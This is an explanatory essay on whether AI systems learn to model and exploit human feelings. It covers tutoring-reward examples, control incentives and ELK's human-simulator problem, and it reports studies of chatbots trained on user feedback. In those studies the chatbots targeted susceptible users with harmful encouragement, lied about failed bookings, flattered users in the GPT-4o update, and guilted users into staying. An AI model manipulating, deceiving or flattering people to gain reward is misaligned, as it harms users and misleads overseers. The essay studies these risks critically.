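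Writing may offer a way around this, because writers often distinguish what someone wanted from what they did out of nervousness. A language model that learns to continue "She left early, though she had been looking forward to it for weeks, because" has to learn which explanations people find plausible. It also learns that people treat "I wish I could have stayed" as evidence that the speaker wanted to stay.

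This does not refute the theorem, because text is also human behaviour, and countless theories about the writers' preferences would fit it. The model acquires the usual assumptions because they help it predict what people write, but the text does not prove them right.

The assumptions about psychology in written text also conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. People disagree about which choices are rational, and the order of survey questions can change what they say about their own values. A model trained on writing from many cultures therefore learns several folk psychologies, and the one it applies to a person may not be the one that person would use.

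### Changing the puzzle

If a language model has learned how minds work, and not just how familiar stories go, it should still answer correctly when someone changes the story. Researchers often test this with *false-belief* puzzles. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, cannot see inside it, and reads the label. The model should answer that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate.

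*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) notes that researchers who gave such puzzles to language models in 2023 reached conflicting conclusions. Some models appeared to solve them, but the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that models failed after trivial changes, such as making the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn. The models still answered "chocolate", presumably because that is how the story normally ends. Another 2023 paper was titled *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* Like Pfungst's blinders, the transparent bag separated two clues that normally go together, in this case the story's usual ending and what Sam would believe.

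These failures once supported the case for explicit models of the mind. Houlihan and colleagues argued in 2023 that neural networks were not yet close to the causal reasoning people develop in childhood, and that models would need built-in structure to capture the full range of social understanding. That argument is weaker now that language models outscore the average person on written tests of emotional intelligence, although those tests do not systematically vary the problems.

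Most researchers remain sceptical of language models' theory of mind, according to Cuzzolin's survey from June 2026. One set of 68 tasks mentioned in the survey adds ten kinds of complication to the usual puzzles. But the survey draws heavily on tests of older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4o, and their failures are weak evidence about the much more capable models released since.

Two experiments described earlier altered problems for somewhat newer models, with mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of fear responded to a more dangerous dose of painkillers, as it should have. But irrelevant user profiles, which the models should have ignored, changed most models' scores on questions about fictional characters.

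A good test would therefore include both kinds of change. In the popcorn puzzle, making the bag transparent should change the answer, while replacing the popcorn with pretzels should not. For the party guest, researchers could add that she had spent an hour outside working up the courage to go in, which makes anxiety more likely, or that she was wearing a green coat, which should make no difference. A model that had learned only the usual explanation for leaving a party early would probably give it each time.

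## Why would a system with another goal model human feelings?

A language model learns about feelings because this helps it predict the next word. A system that learns from reward can also learn about them, because a person's feelings may affect which action works best. How much this helps the system depends on what it can do and what it can already observe.

### A tutoring program rewarded for finished lessons

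Suppose a company rewards a tutoring program whenever a pupil finishes a lesson. Feelings are not part of the reward. Of the pupils who start a lesson, 60% are calm and 40% are frustrated. The program can give each pupil either a hint or a harder problem. The table shows the probability that the pupil then finishes.

| Action | Calm pupil | Frustrated pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Harder problem | 0.8 | 0.2 |

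If the program cannot tell the moods apart, it has to treat everyone alike. It then gets at best 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64, by giving everyone hints, since giving everyone harder problems yields only 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If it knows each pupil's mood, it can give harder problems to the calm pupils and hints to the frustrated ones, which yields 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76.

The difference of 0.12 is the *value of information* about mood, a measure that the decision theorist Ronald Howard introduced in 1966. For a variable *X*, an action *a* and a reward *U*, it is

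VoI(*X*) = E[maxₐ E(*U* | *a*, *X*)] − maxₐ E(*U* | *a*)

where E means the average. The first term is the average reward if the system learns *X* and then picks the best action. The second is the average reward if it has to pick without knowing *X*.

A real program would have to guess the mood from a cue such as slow typing. Say the cue is right for 80% of calm pupils and 80% of frustrated ones. A program that follows it gets

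0.6 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) + 0.4 × (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.696

so the cue is worth 0.056, a little less than half the value of knowing the mood for certain.

A weaker cue may not help the program. A harder problem is the better choice only if the pupil is more than 71% likely to be calm. Suppose the cue is right 60% of the time. The probability that the pupil is calm rises from 60% to 69% when the cue indicates calm, and falls to 50% when it indicates frustration. Both are below 71%, so the program gives a hint either way, and 64% of pupils finish, as before. The cue carries some information about mood, but a cue must be right more than 62.5% of the time to improve this decision.

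Even perfect knowledge of pupils' feelings can be useless to the program. If only 50% of calm pupils finished after a harder problem, a hint would be best for everyone, so knowing who was frustrated would not improve the program's results.

### Knowing a mood and changing it

So far the program has only reacted to moods, but a tutor's choices also affect them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse such situations with *causal influence diagrams*. These show a decision, the reward and other relevant variables, with arrows for direct effects. An arrow into the decision means that the system observes something before it acts. The tutor's diagram has these arrows:

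- initial mood → cue → action
- initial mood → later mood → finishing the lesson
- action → later mood
- action → finishing the lesson

The pupil's mood appears twice because the program may observe the initial mood before it acts but can observe the later mood only after acting. Everitt and colleagues therefore define value of information only for variables that the decision cannot affect.

They also define two kinds of incentive. A system has a *response incentive* on a variable if acting optimally requires it to respond to at least some changes in that variable. It has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can affect its reward by influencing that variable. In a diagram, an instrumental control incentive is possible only if arrows lead from the action to the variable and on to the reward.

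A system can benefit from information without being able to respond to it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pilot who would benefit from knowing the altitude but cannot respond to it because the altitude sensors are irreparably broken. A tutoring program with no cue to a student's mood is in the same position.

A program can also respond to an event that it would gain nothing from being told about. Suppose the program can see a pupil's initial mood, and a quarrel at breakfast affects the lesson only by causing frustration. Telling the program about the quarrel would not help, because it already knows the mood. But the quarrel still changes what the program does, since without it the pupil would have been calm and would have got a harder problem.

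A reason to change a feeling is a separate matter. Suppose the program can also send an encouraging message before it gives the hint or the harder problem. The message calms some of the frustrated pupils and has no effect on calm ones. The table shows the best completion rate the program can achieve.

| What the program can do | Mood unknown | Initial mood known | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
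| Hint or harder problem only | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Also send a message that calms half the frustrated pupils | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Also send a message that calms all of them | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the last row, the program sends everyone the message and then a harder problem. Changing people's moods helps it a lot, but information about their moods doesn't help at all. In the first row, information about moods helps, but the program has no way to change them. A system could therefore be very good at influencing people's feelings without being able to tell what any particular person feels.

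Everitt and colleagues test for an instrumental control incentive by asking whether the reward would differ if the action affected the variable differently but was otherwise the same. With the message that always works, 80% of pupils finish. If the program did the same things but the pupils stayed in their original moods, only 56% would finish, so the change in mood accounts for the entire 24-point difference.

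This calculation doesn't require the change to be good for the pupil. Suppose that telling pupils their classmates are ahead makes them anxious, and that anxious pupils finish 90% of their lessons. The program would then earn the most by making every pupil anxious, including the calm ones. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system may get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

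One proposed remedy is to reward such a system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original, uninfluenced user would make. Changing the user's opinions or mood would then bring no extra reward. The same remedy would stop the tutor from making pupils anxious, but it would also remove the tutor's incentive to calm them.

Removing the control incentive does not prevent harm either. A harder problem might leave a pupil miserable all evening after the lesson. The program gains nothing from the misery, so it has no incentive to cause it, but it also has no reason to avoid it.

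*MONA* (2025) applies the control-incentive test to systems that act repeatedly. An ordinary reward-trained agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. A tutor trained to maximise finished lessons over a school year could therefore have a reason in October to influence how pupils feel in May. The paper's training method, also called MONA, removes the incentive to control later states by optimising each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The agent still has an incentive to obtain approval, so the overseer's feelings could matter.

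These diagrams show which incentives are possible, but not how strong they are. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that an analyst has to know what causes what. Analysts often don't know this about feelings.

### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

The value-of-information argument shows only that a system could do better by tracking a feeling. Several theorems address the stronger claim that a system must track it to do well, though none is specifically about feelings.

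*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The paper defines a *world model* as a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities. Each is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. A tutor's world model might include an estimate of how likely a joke is to calm a frustrated pupil.

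The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the probabilities of an action's outcomes in a given state never change. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, sees the state completely, and acts without randomness. It accepts goals made of steps, such as "calm the pupil, then get them to finish a lesson", and the largest number of steps is the goal's *depth*, *n*.

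The agent does not have to be perfect. It has to satisfy a *regret bound*, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent on every goal up to depth *n*:

*P*(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − *δ*) × *P*(best possible agent succeeds)

If *δ* is 0.1, for example, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as possible. The theorem says that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability, with an error of at most

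|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

With *δ* = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore know its environment more accurately.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. For example, a tutor might have to tell a joke to a frustrated pupil on ten separate occasions. With its first action, it chooses between two goals: the joke calms the pupil at most *r* times, or more than *r* times. If the joke works 70% of the time, an ideal agent offered *r* = 6 picks "more than six", which has a 65% chance. Offered *r* = 7, it picks "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. The switch between 6 and 7 shows that the joke works about seven times in ten. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the error bound depends on *δ*. Repeating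 the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's main assumption. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

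A second theorem in the same paper shows that short-sighted agents, which must reach every goal in one step, don't need a world model. They only need to identify the action most likely to work. For example, the best choice for a calm pupil is the same whether harder problems work for 80% or 99% of calm pupils, so the original tutor could choose perfectly without estimating that percentage.

### When the mood is hidden

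The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state, which is a serious limitation here because a pupil's mood is not visible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may act at random. The extension requires *δ* to be below one half, because otherwise an agent could toss a coin between the two bets every time and its choices would reveal nothing.

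The extension still defines the goals in terms of the true state. In the joke example, the tutor's success would depend on whether the pupil was really calm, even if nobody, including the tutor, could tell. Cifuentes points out the odd result that, after placing its first bet, an agent can do as well as possible by acting at random, and can achieve a goal without realising it.

The theorem does not hold if the goals concern only what the agent can observe. For example, an agent that observes nothing can do as well as possible on such goals without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem fail. Real systems earn reward for clicks, ratings and finished lessons, which are observable, and speed usually matters. The theorem therefore does not show that a tutor or a recommender must learn how people feel.

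*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) presents a result closer to the tutor's problem. It studies agents that must work out from experience which of several hidden conditions they face. If two conditions look the same at some point but require different actions, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in each.

In the tutoring example, the best possible completion rate is 80% for calm pupils and 70% for frustrated ones. A program that comes within two percentage points of both rates must set harder problems for at least 90% of the calm pupils and at most 4% of the frustrated ones. If the two groups' screens look identical when the program chooses a problem, it can do this only by using information it has stored about the pupils.

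Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a simple maze, where an agent walks down a corridor to a fork and has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In one version of the maze, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent gets no warning. Agents that could use only their current position succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 75% to 88% for agents with some memory of their earlier moves.

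The researchers then trained a probe to tell from each agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. When an agent first reached the fork, the probe did no better than chance. After the agent had tried one arm and come back, the probe was right 97% to 100% of the time for agents with memory. Those agents had learned to represent whether the controls were swapped, though nobody had trained them to report it, because it affected which move to make. A tutor might learn to represent a pupil's mood for the same reason.

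*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how much an agent loses by failing to make such distinctions. Suppose two pupils have just given the same answer, but the rest of the lesson suggests that one has an 80% chance of quitting and the other a 20% chance. The program has to bet on whether each will quit. If its memory doesn't distinguish them, it will be right half the time on average, when it could have been right 80% of the time, a loss of 37.5%. Nayebi's theorems use average performance, so they allow an agent to do badly on some tasks.

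The same paper argues that agents facing changing conditions will need lasting internal variables that resemble basic functions of emotion. These variables would influence the agent's own behaviour across many tasks, as a mood does in a person, but they would not model anyone else's feelings.

### From useful distinctions to emotions

These theorems show that some agents must distinguish situations that require different actions, but not that the distinctions will match human emotions. Suppose frustrated, tired and distracted pupils all do best with a hint. The tutor then needs only one internal category for all three, "give a hint". Yamin and colleagues explicitly allow this, because their theorem applies only to conditions that require different actions. Nayebi makes a similar point, that no such theorem can prove an agent must make distinctions that don't affect how well it meets its goals.

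The system may also not store information about a feeling in a separate place. Richens and colleagues recover a world model from an agent's choices, but they note that this does not show how the agent uses it. A network could have all the relevant information about frustration spread across thousands of numbers that also reflect the difficulty of the exercise and the time of day.

A system also has more reason to distinguish between feelings if it has a wide range of goals. A chatbot that helps people write difficult letters, settle arguments and prepare for interviews has to respond to feelings in many different ways. In at least some of those conversations, a frustrated person will need a different reply from a tired one. Even a very accurate spam filter doesn't need to make such distinctions.

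Finally, the theorems describe agents that already perform well, and training may not produce such an agent. In the maze, an agent without memory that was told whether the controls were swapped succeeded every time, but an agent with memory that was told the same thing succeeded only 78% of the time. It had the information it needed but had not learned to use it reliably. The agents that scored 19% could have scored 50% by always choosing the same direction.

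The tutor could get stuck in a similar way. If it starts by giving everyone hints, 64% of pupils finish, which may look good enough. Unless it sometimes tries harder problems, it will never collect data showing that calm pupils do better with them, and it will have no training signal for learning who is calm.

### Predicting the judges

Many systems earn reward from people's judgements rather than from a count of finished lessons, which may give them a reason to model the people judging. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem using an imagined system that predicts what cameras will show and chooses actions that lead to good-looking results. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that they "show happy humans regardless of what's really happening".

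The obvious precaution is to train the system to answer questions about what is really happening, using answers from human judges. But two different strategies can do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* reports what the system has worked out, while a *human simulator* predicts what a judge would believe after watching the same footage. In the standard example, the system guards a diamond. If a thief takes it and leaves the camera showing a diamond on its pedestal, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. As long as the judges' answers are all correct, both strategies give the same answers, so training can't favor one over the other.

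The argument is stronger for feelings than for diamonds, because people often misjudge feelings, as the earlier comparison of observers' ratings with speakers' own reports showed. Suppose judges watch 100 recordings of pupils and misread 20 of them, perhaps because the pupils smiled politely while they were upset. A system that reports what the pupils felt will agree with the judges 80 times, while one that predicts the judges' answers will agree 100 times and earn more reward.

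A direct translator may be simpler because it does not need a model of the judge, so training might favour it. But how much simpler it is depends on how hard the judge is to imitate, and a rule like "smiling means happy" is easy to learn.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a possible remedy and its weakness. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, so developers could reward systems whose answers vary more. The system could get around this by picking at random among the explanations a judge would consider possible. It might then report that one smiling pupil is content and another is hiding disappointment, whatever either pupil feels.

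In a more cynical example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a questioner asks a model for a superintelligent insight. The model calculates what the questioner is most likely to believe and replies, "All problems are caused by your outgroup," which delights the questioner.

This argument concerns judges' beliefs, so it does not by itself show that a system will model their emotions. The system would have a reason to model those emotions if they affected its ratings. If flattery pleases a judge and a pleased judge gives higher marks, the system has an instrumental control incentive, meaning that influencing the judge's mood would help it get higher ratings. Only experiments on reward-trained models can show whether systems act on this incentive.

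### Are surface cues enough?

The best objection is that a system may get most of the benefit without modelling feelings. The tutor that used typing speed could simply give a hint whenever the pupil typed slowly, without representing frustration. Similarly, Clever Hans needed only to notice a movement of the head. *Position* (2024), a paper about tests of theory of mind, makes the general point that an agent does not necessarily need a model of another agent's mind to act well towards it.

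For a narrow system this objection is often right. The typing rule gains 0.056 of a possible 0.12. A full model of the pupil's mood could add at most another 0.064, and only if the pupil's behaviour revealed the mood perfectly. If learning such a model takes a lot of data or capacity, a small program will probably do better using them for something else, such as working out which exercises are too hard.

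The rule can lower the completion rate when circumstances change. Suppose the company starts selling the program for tablets, where 60% of calm pupils type slowly but only 40% of frustrated pupils do, because many of the frustrated ones jab at the screen. Treating slow typing as a sign of frustration is then right for only 40% of each group. Following the rule gives a completion rate of 0.568, which is worse than ignoring typing speed and giving everyone a hint. A program that must work on many devices therefore has a reason to use other cues as well, such as wrong answers and long pauses.

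Combining cues blurs the distinction between a surface rule and a model of mood. If three cues are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, which raises the completion rate to 0.727. To use the majority, the program has to combine typing delays, mistakes and pauses into a single estimate that rises with them. That estimate would track frustration fairly well, but it would not include why the pupil was frustrated or what frustration is like.

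An estimate of a student's mood becomes more useful to a tutoring system as more decisions depend on it. A system that only chooses between hints and harder problems can manage with a rule for that choice. Without an estimate of mood, one that also decides when to suggest a break, how to word a correction and whether to write to a parent would need a separate rule for each decision, and would have to relearn every rule whenever the cues to mood changed. If all the decisions use the same estimate, the system has to relearn only how the cues relate to mood. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) similarly notes that a system can learn to act without explicitly modelling the world, but that acting well often requires it to capture the relevant parts implicitly.

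Some evidence suggests that modelling other minds is an advantage only under certain conditions. *Theory of Mind and Optimistic Beliefs Emerge in a Sequential Dilemma* (Lenaerts, Saponara et al., 2026) reports a simulation of a population of agents playing a game. Some strategies took account of other players' beliefs and intentions, and these came to dominate, provided that the agents were imperfectly rational and that higher future gains were uncertain. The game did not involve feelings, but a tutor that works with the same pupils for a year faces both conditions, because the pupils do not always act in their own interest and the tutor cannot be sure that patience today will lead to more finished lessons in the spring.

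## Have trained systems used people's feelings to gain reward?

A tutoring program could get more lessons finished by tracking its pupils' moods, but that does not show that any trained system has learned to do something similar. To show that, researchers need evidence for three separate claims:

- **Inference:** the system works out something about what a person feels.
- **Use:** it acts differently because of that inference.
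- **Learning from reward:** it does so because reward favoured this in training.

One of the three claims can be true without the others. For example, a chatbot may have learned to comfort grieving users from novels, without any reward. Another may have learned from reward to praise everyone, without inferring anything about them. One set of experiments nearly supports all three claims, but its users were simulated.

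### Training a chatbot to please simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, to earn approval in four settings:

- **Therapy:** users describe a problem, such as gambling or an urge to steal, and hope for encouragement.
- **Booking:** users ask for a ticket or a reservation, but the booking tool fails, and they cannot see the failure.
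- **Advice:** users wonder whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who go ahead have a good experience and give higher ratings afterwards.
- **Politics:** users ask questions that reveal their own opinions.

Another copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini did. In each round, the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up from the user and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on this feedback.

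The chatbot had already had safety training and behaved well at first in nearly every case, but within a few rounds it became harmful. One simulated user, a pharmacist, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot replied, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings." In the booking setting, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of their trips. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of Llama, also became much more harmful.

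These results show that reward can teach a chatbot to please people in ways that harm them. Every user rewarded the same kind of reply, so the chatbot could have learned this without telling users apart.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Susceptible users rated encouragement highly, while the others preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with a profile of the user, which described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

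Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers also gave it descriptions of two users who differed only in their character traits, and it encouraged the susceptible one but not the other.

An example with invented ratings shows how little reward is at stake. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8.

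| What the chatbot does | Average rating with 2% susceptible |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.94 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 8.02 |

Knowing who is susceptible and targeting them raises the average by just 0.08 points. Flattering everyone would be disastrous, so the experiment rules out indiscriminate flattery as an explanation of what this chatbot learned.

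But gullibility is a lasting trait, not a feeling, and the chatbot could read it in the profile. Williams and colleagues also worried that the word "gullible" made it too obvious which users to exploit. They ran four more versions in which half the users were susceptible.

| How susceptible users differed from others | What happened |
|---|---|
| Their messages fairly clearly invited encouragement | The chatbot learned to behave harmfully faster than with the profiles |
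| Their messages differed only subtly | It struggled to tell users apart after one message but not after two |
| Their opening messages did not differ | It behaved harmfully with 75% of susceptible users and 20% of others |
| Their profiles suggested they liked red, not blue | It learned faster than with the profiles about gullibility |

The colour version is the most revealing because a fondness for red, which has nothing to do with feelings, worked at least as well as a description of someone's character. The chatbot learned from reward to use whatever predicted a good rating.

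The version with identical openings is closer to reading a person, because the chatbot had to learn from how the user responded. It made many errors, which would matter far more if susceptible users were rare. Among 1,000 users of whom 20 were susceptible, the same error rates would mean harmful conversations with 15 susceptible users and 196 others. With the invented ratings, the chatbot would average 6.82, compared with 7.94 for giving everyone sound advice. If half the users were susceptible, the same behaviour would earn 7.4, compared with 6.5 for sound advice. Williams and colleagues also expect the error rates to depend on how common susceptible users are. The 2% result therefore probably required traits that were easy to read.

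The experiments are strong evidence that a system can learn from reward and use information about a user, but weak evidence that it infers feelings. The users were also simulated, most of them by Llama, the same model that the researchers were training, so it may have learned what gets a good response from Llama rather than from people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their settings are unrealistic and say that they wanted to show what could happen, not how often it would.

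They also had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. This reasoning may not show that the chatbot was considering how users felt, because the researchers had not included written reasoning in its training, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

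Targeting would be hard to notice from outside. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because those tests did not include users like those it had learned to exploit. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking rather than lie to them.

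### The GPT-4o update and flattery for everyone

A related problem affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, more *sycophantic*. It told people what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

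OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

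A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward, the honest answer earns more, 7.4 to 5.8, but if the two count equally, the flattering answer earns more, 7 to 6.5.

The episode is evidence that reward from real people can teach a model to flatter. OpenAI changed several things at once, so it was not a controlled experiment, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. The episode also provides no clear evidence that the model inferred anyone's feelings. A model that agrees with every message will also agree with angry ones, so it could fuel a user's anger without detecting it.

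A system can earn reward by flattering everyone if nearly everyone likes it. In OpenAI's small trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's existing view. Participants preferred flattering models even when those models gave bad advice. If almost all users react like this, a system would earn little extra reward by working out how each one feels, just as the tutor did not need to identify frustrated pupils once it had a message that calmed them all.

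The simplest explanation of the GPT-4o episode is therefore that the model flattered users indiscriminately. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general. A model that remembers its users could learn to flatter each of them differently, but OpenAI's account does not show that GPT-4o did.

### Warm models and sad users

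A model can also respond to particular feelings without learning to do so from reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. Nobody rated the models' answers during this training, so it did not reward them for gaining approval.

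The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On plain questions, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness, and shrank to 5.2 points when the added sentence expressed admiration for the model or deference to it. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

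Warm models were also especially likely to agree with users' mistakes. In the researchers' illustration, a user who feels down about everything suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

Training on cold replies caused no such damage. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The training process itself therefore did not cause the damage, though the cold and warm replies may have differed in other ways.

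The warm models responded differently to sadness than to other feelings, which a general increase in agreeableness would not explain. This difference is evidence that the models both inferred users' feelings and used them, although the inference was easy because the users said how they felt. The study provides no evidence that the models learned this from reward. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that they may have picked up the pattern from human conversation, where people often soften the truth for someone who is struggling. If a chatbot trained on approval also went easy on sad users, its developers could not assume that approval had taught it to do so.

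### "Seeking validation"

The warmth study measured only behaviour. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what models assume about users by asking the models to describe what a user might be thinking or looking for. For messages about personal dilemmas and conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation".

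The researchers then asked for scores from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as whether the user wanted emotional support, wanted information or was in the right. They trained probes to predict these scores from the internal activity of two Llama models, and used the resulting patterns to steer the models' replies. Strengthening assumptions such as "the user is seeking validation" made the replies more validating and less direct, while weakening them had the opposite effect.

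This is evidence that models represent something about what a user wants and that the representation influences their replies. Wanting reassurance is closer to a feeling than gullibility is, but it isn't quite one. Like the "other speaker" vectors in Claude, the patterns are also ambiguous, since a pattern for "this user wants reassurance" would have much the same effect as one for "be reassuring". One result suggests that the labels are imperfect. Cheng and colleagues expected that strengthening the assumption that a user wanted objectivity would make replies less sycophantic, but it made them more evasive.

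Steering had little effect on whether models agreed with false answers to trivia questions. This fits the idea that flattery about personal matters depends partly on a model's assumptions about the user, while agreement with factual errors has other causes, such as gaps in the model's knowledge.

The assumptions were only moderately accurate. When human annotators rated one message higher than another on some assumption, the largest models put the two in the same order about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can therefore use a wrong inference about a person.

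Cheng and colleagues trace the assumptions to conversations between people, not to reward. They showed volunteers messages that implicitly sought validation. The volunteers said the writer mainly wanted reassurance or emotional support 94% of the time when they thought of the message as addressed to a person, but they expected that kind of support only 58% of the time when they imagined sending it to an AI. A model that has learned from human conversation may therefore offer more comfort than its users expect.

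One group answered a question about what the writer was seeking and the other about what they themselves would expect to receive, so part of the gap may come from the wording. In a further test with more similar questions, people also expected more information and practical help from AI. None of this rules out a contribution from reward. Reading out the same assumptions before and after a model's reward training would test that directly.

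### Selling an acorn

*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Representations in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reported that better predictions of emotion went with better results in simulated negotiations, as would be expected if understanding feelings helps a system achieve its goal. According to the group's website, Physics of AI, one language model played a salesperson with a single acorn to sell, and another played the customer. At each turn, the salesperson predicted the customer's emotions, and the researchers compared the predictions with the emotions the customer reported. They measured the salesperson's success by the final price.

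Models that predicted customers' emotions more accurately got higher prices. In one example, GPT-4o described an acorn as a rare one from a line of renowned oaks, offered a satisfaction guarantee, and sold it for $50. GPT-4o-mini misidentified the customer's surprise as anger, responded with polite sympathy, and got $1.

The experiment shows that the models can infer emotions, though a character's and not a person's. It does not show that they used those inferences to sell, because a more capable model may be better at both predicting emotions and selling. A better test would give the same salesperson accurate reports of the customer's emotions in some negotiations and false reports in others. If the accurate reports led to higher prices, the information would be the cause. The experiment also does not test learning from reward, since the models were not trained on the prices they got. *Emergence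 of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, the version of the research published in 2026, leaves out the negotiations.

In that version, a model trained further on its own successful attempts at social tasks recognised surprise in 33.3% of cases, up from 20.0%, but recognised other emotions about as well as before. Surprise accounted for only three of the study's 135 emotion words, so this is slim evidence that pursuing social goals teaches a model about feelings.

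Other negotiating systems are designed to use emotion. In *EmoDistill* (2026), a small language model learns which emotion to express at each stage of a negotiation and how to turn it into a bargaining move. If such a system gets better deals, that shows emotion is useful in bargaining, but not that a system would learn this without being designed to.

### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or partners, and their makers have an interest in keeping people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) tested how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT played a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six platforms, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some companions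 implied that they would be hurt if the user left, some pressed the user with questions, and others carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

Nobody can tell from the replies alone why the companions did this. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Design:** the company, or whoever wrote the character, may have told the chatbot to keep users talking. A character described as a jealous partner might object to goodbyes even without such an instruction.
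- **Imitation:** the underlying model may have learned from fiction and real conversations how a clingy partner talks.
- **Reward:** the company may have trained the chatbot on signals such as the length of conversations, and pleas to stay may have earned more reward.

The last possibility is realistic because some developers already retrain chatbots on data from real users, as Williams and colleagues note. To distinguish the three, researchers would need the apps' instructions and versions of the models from before and after any such training. Design would be the likely cause if removing the instructions stopped the pleas, while reward would be the likely cause if the pleas appeared only after training on engagement.

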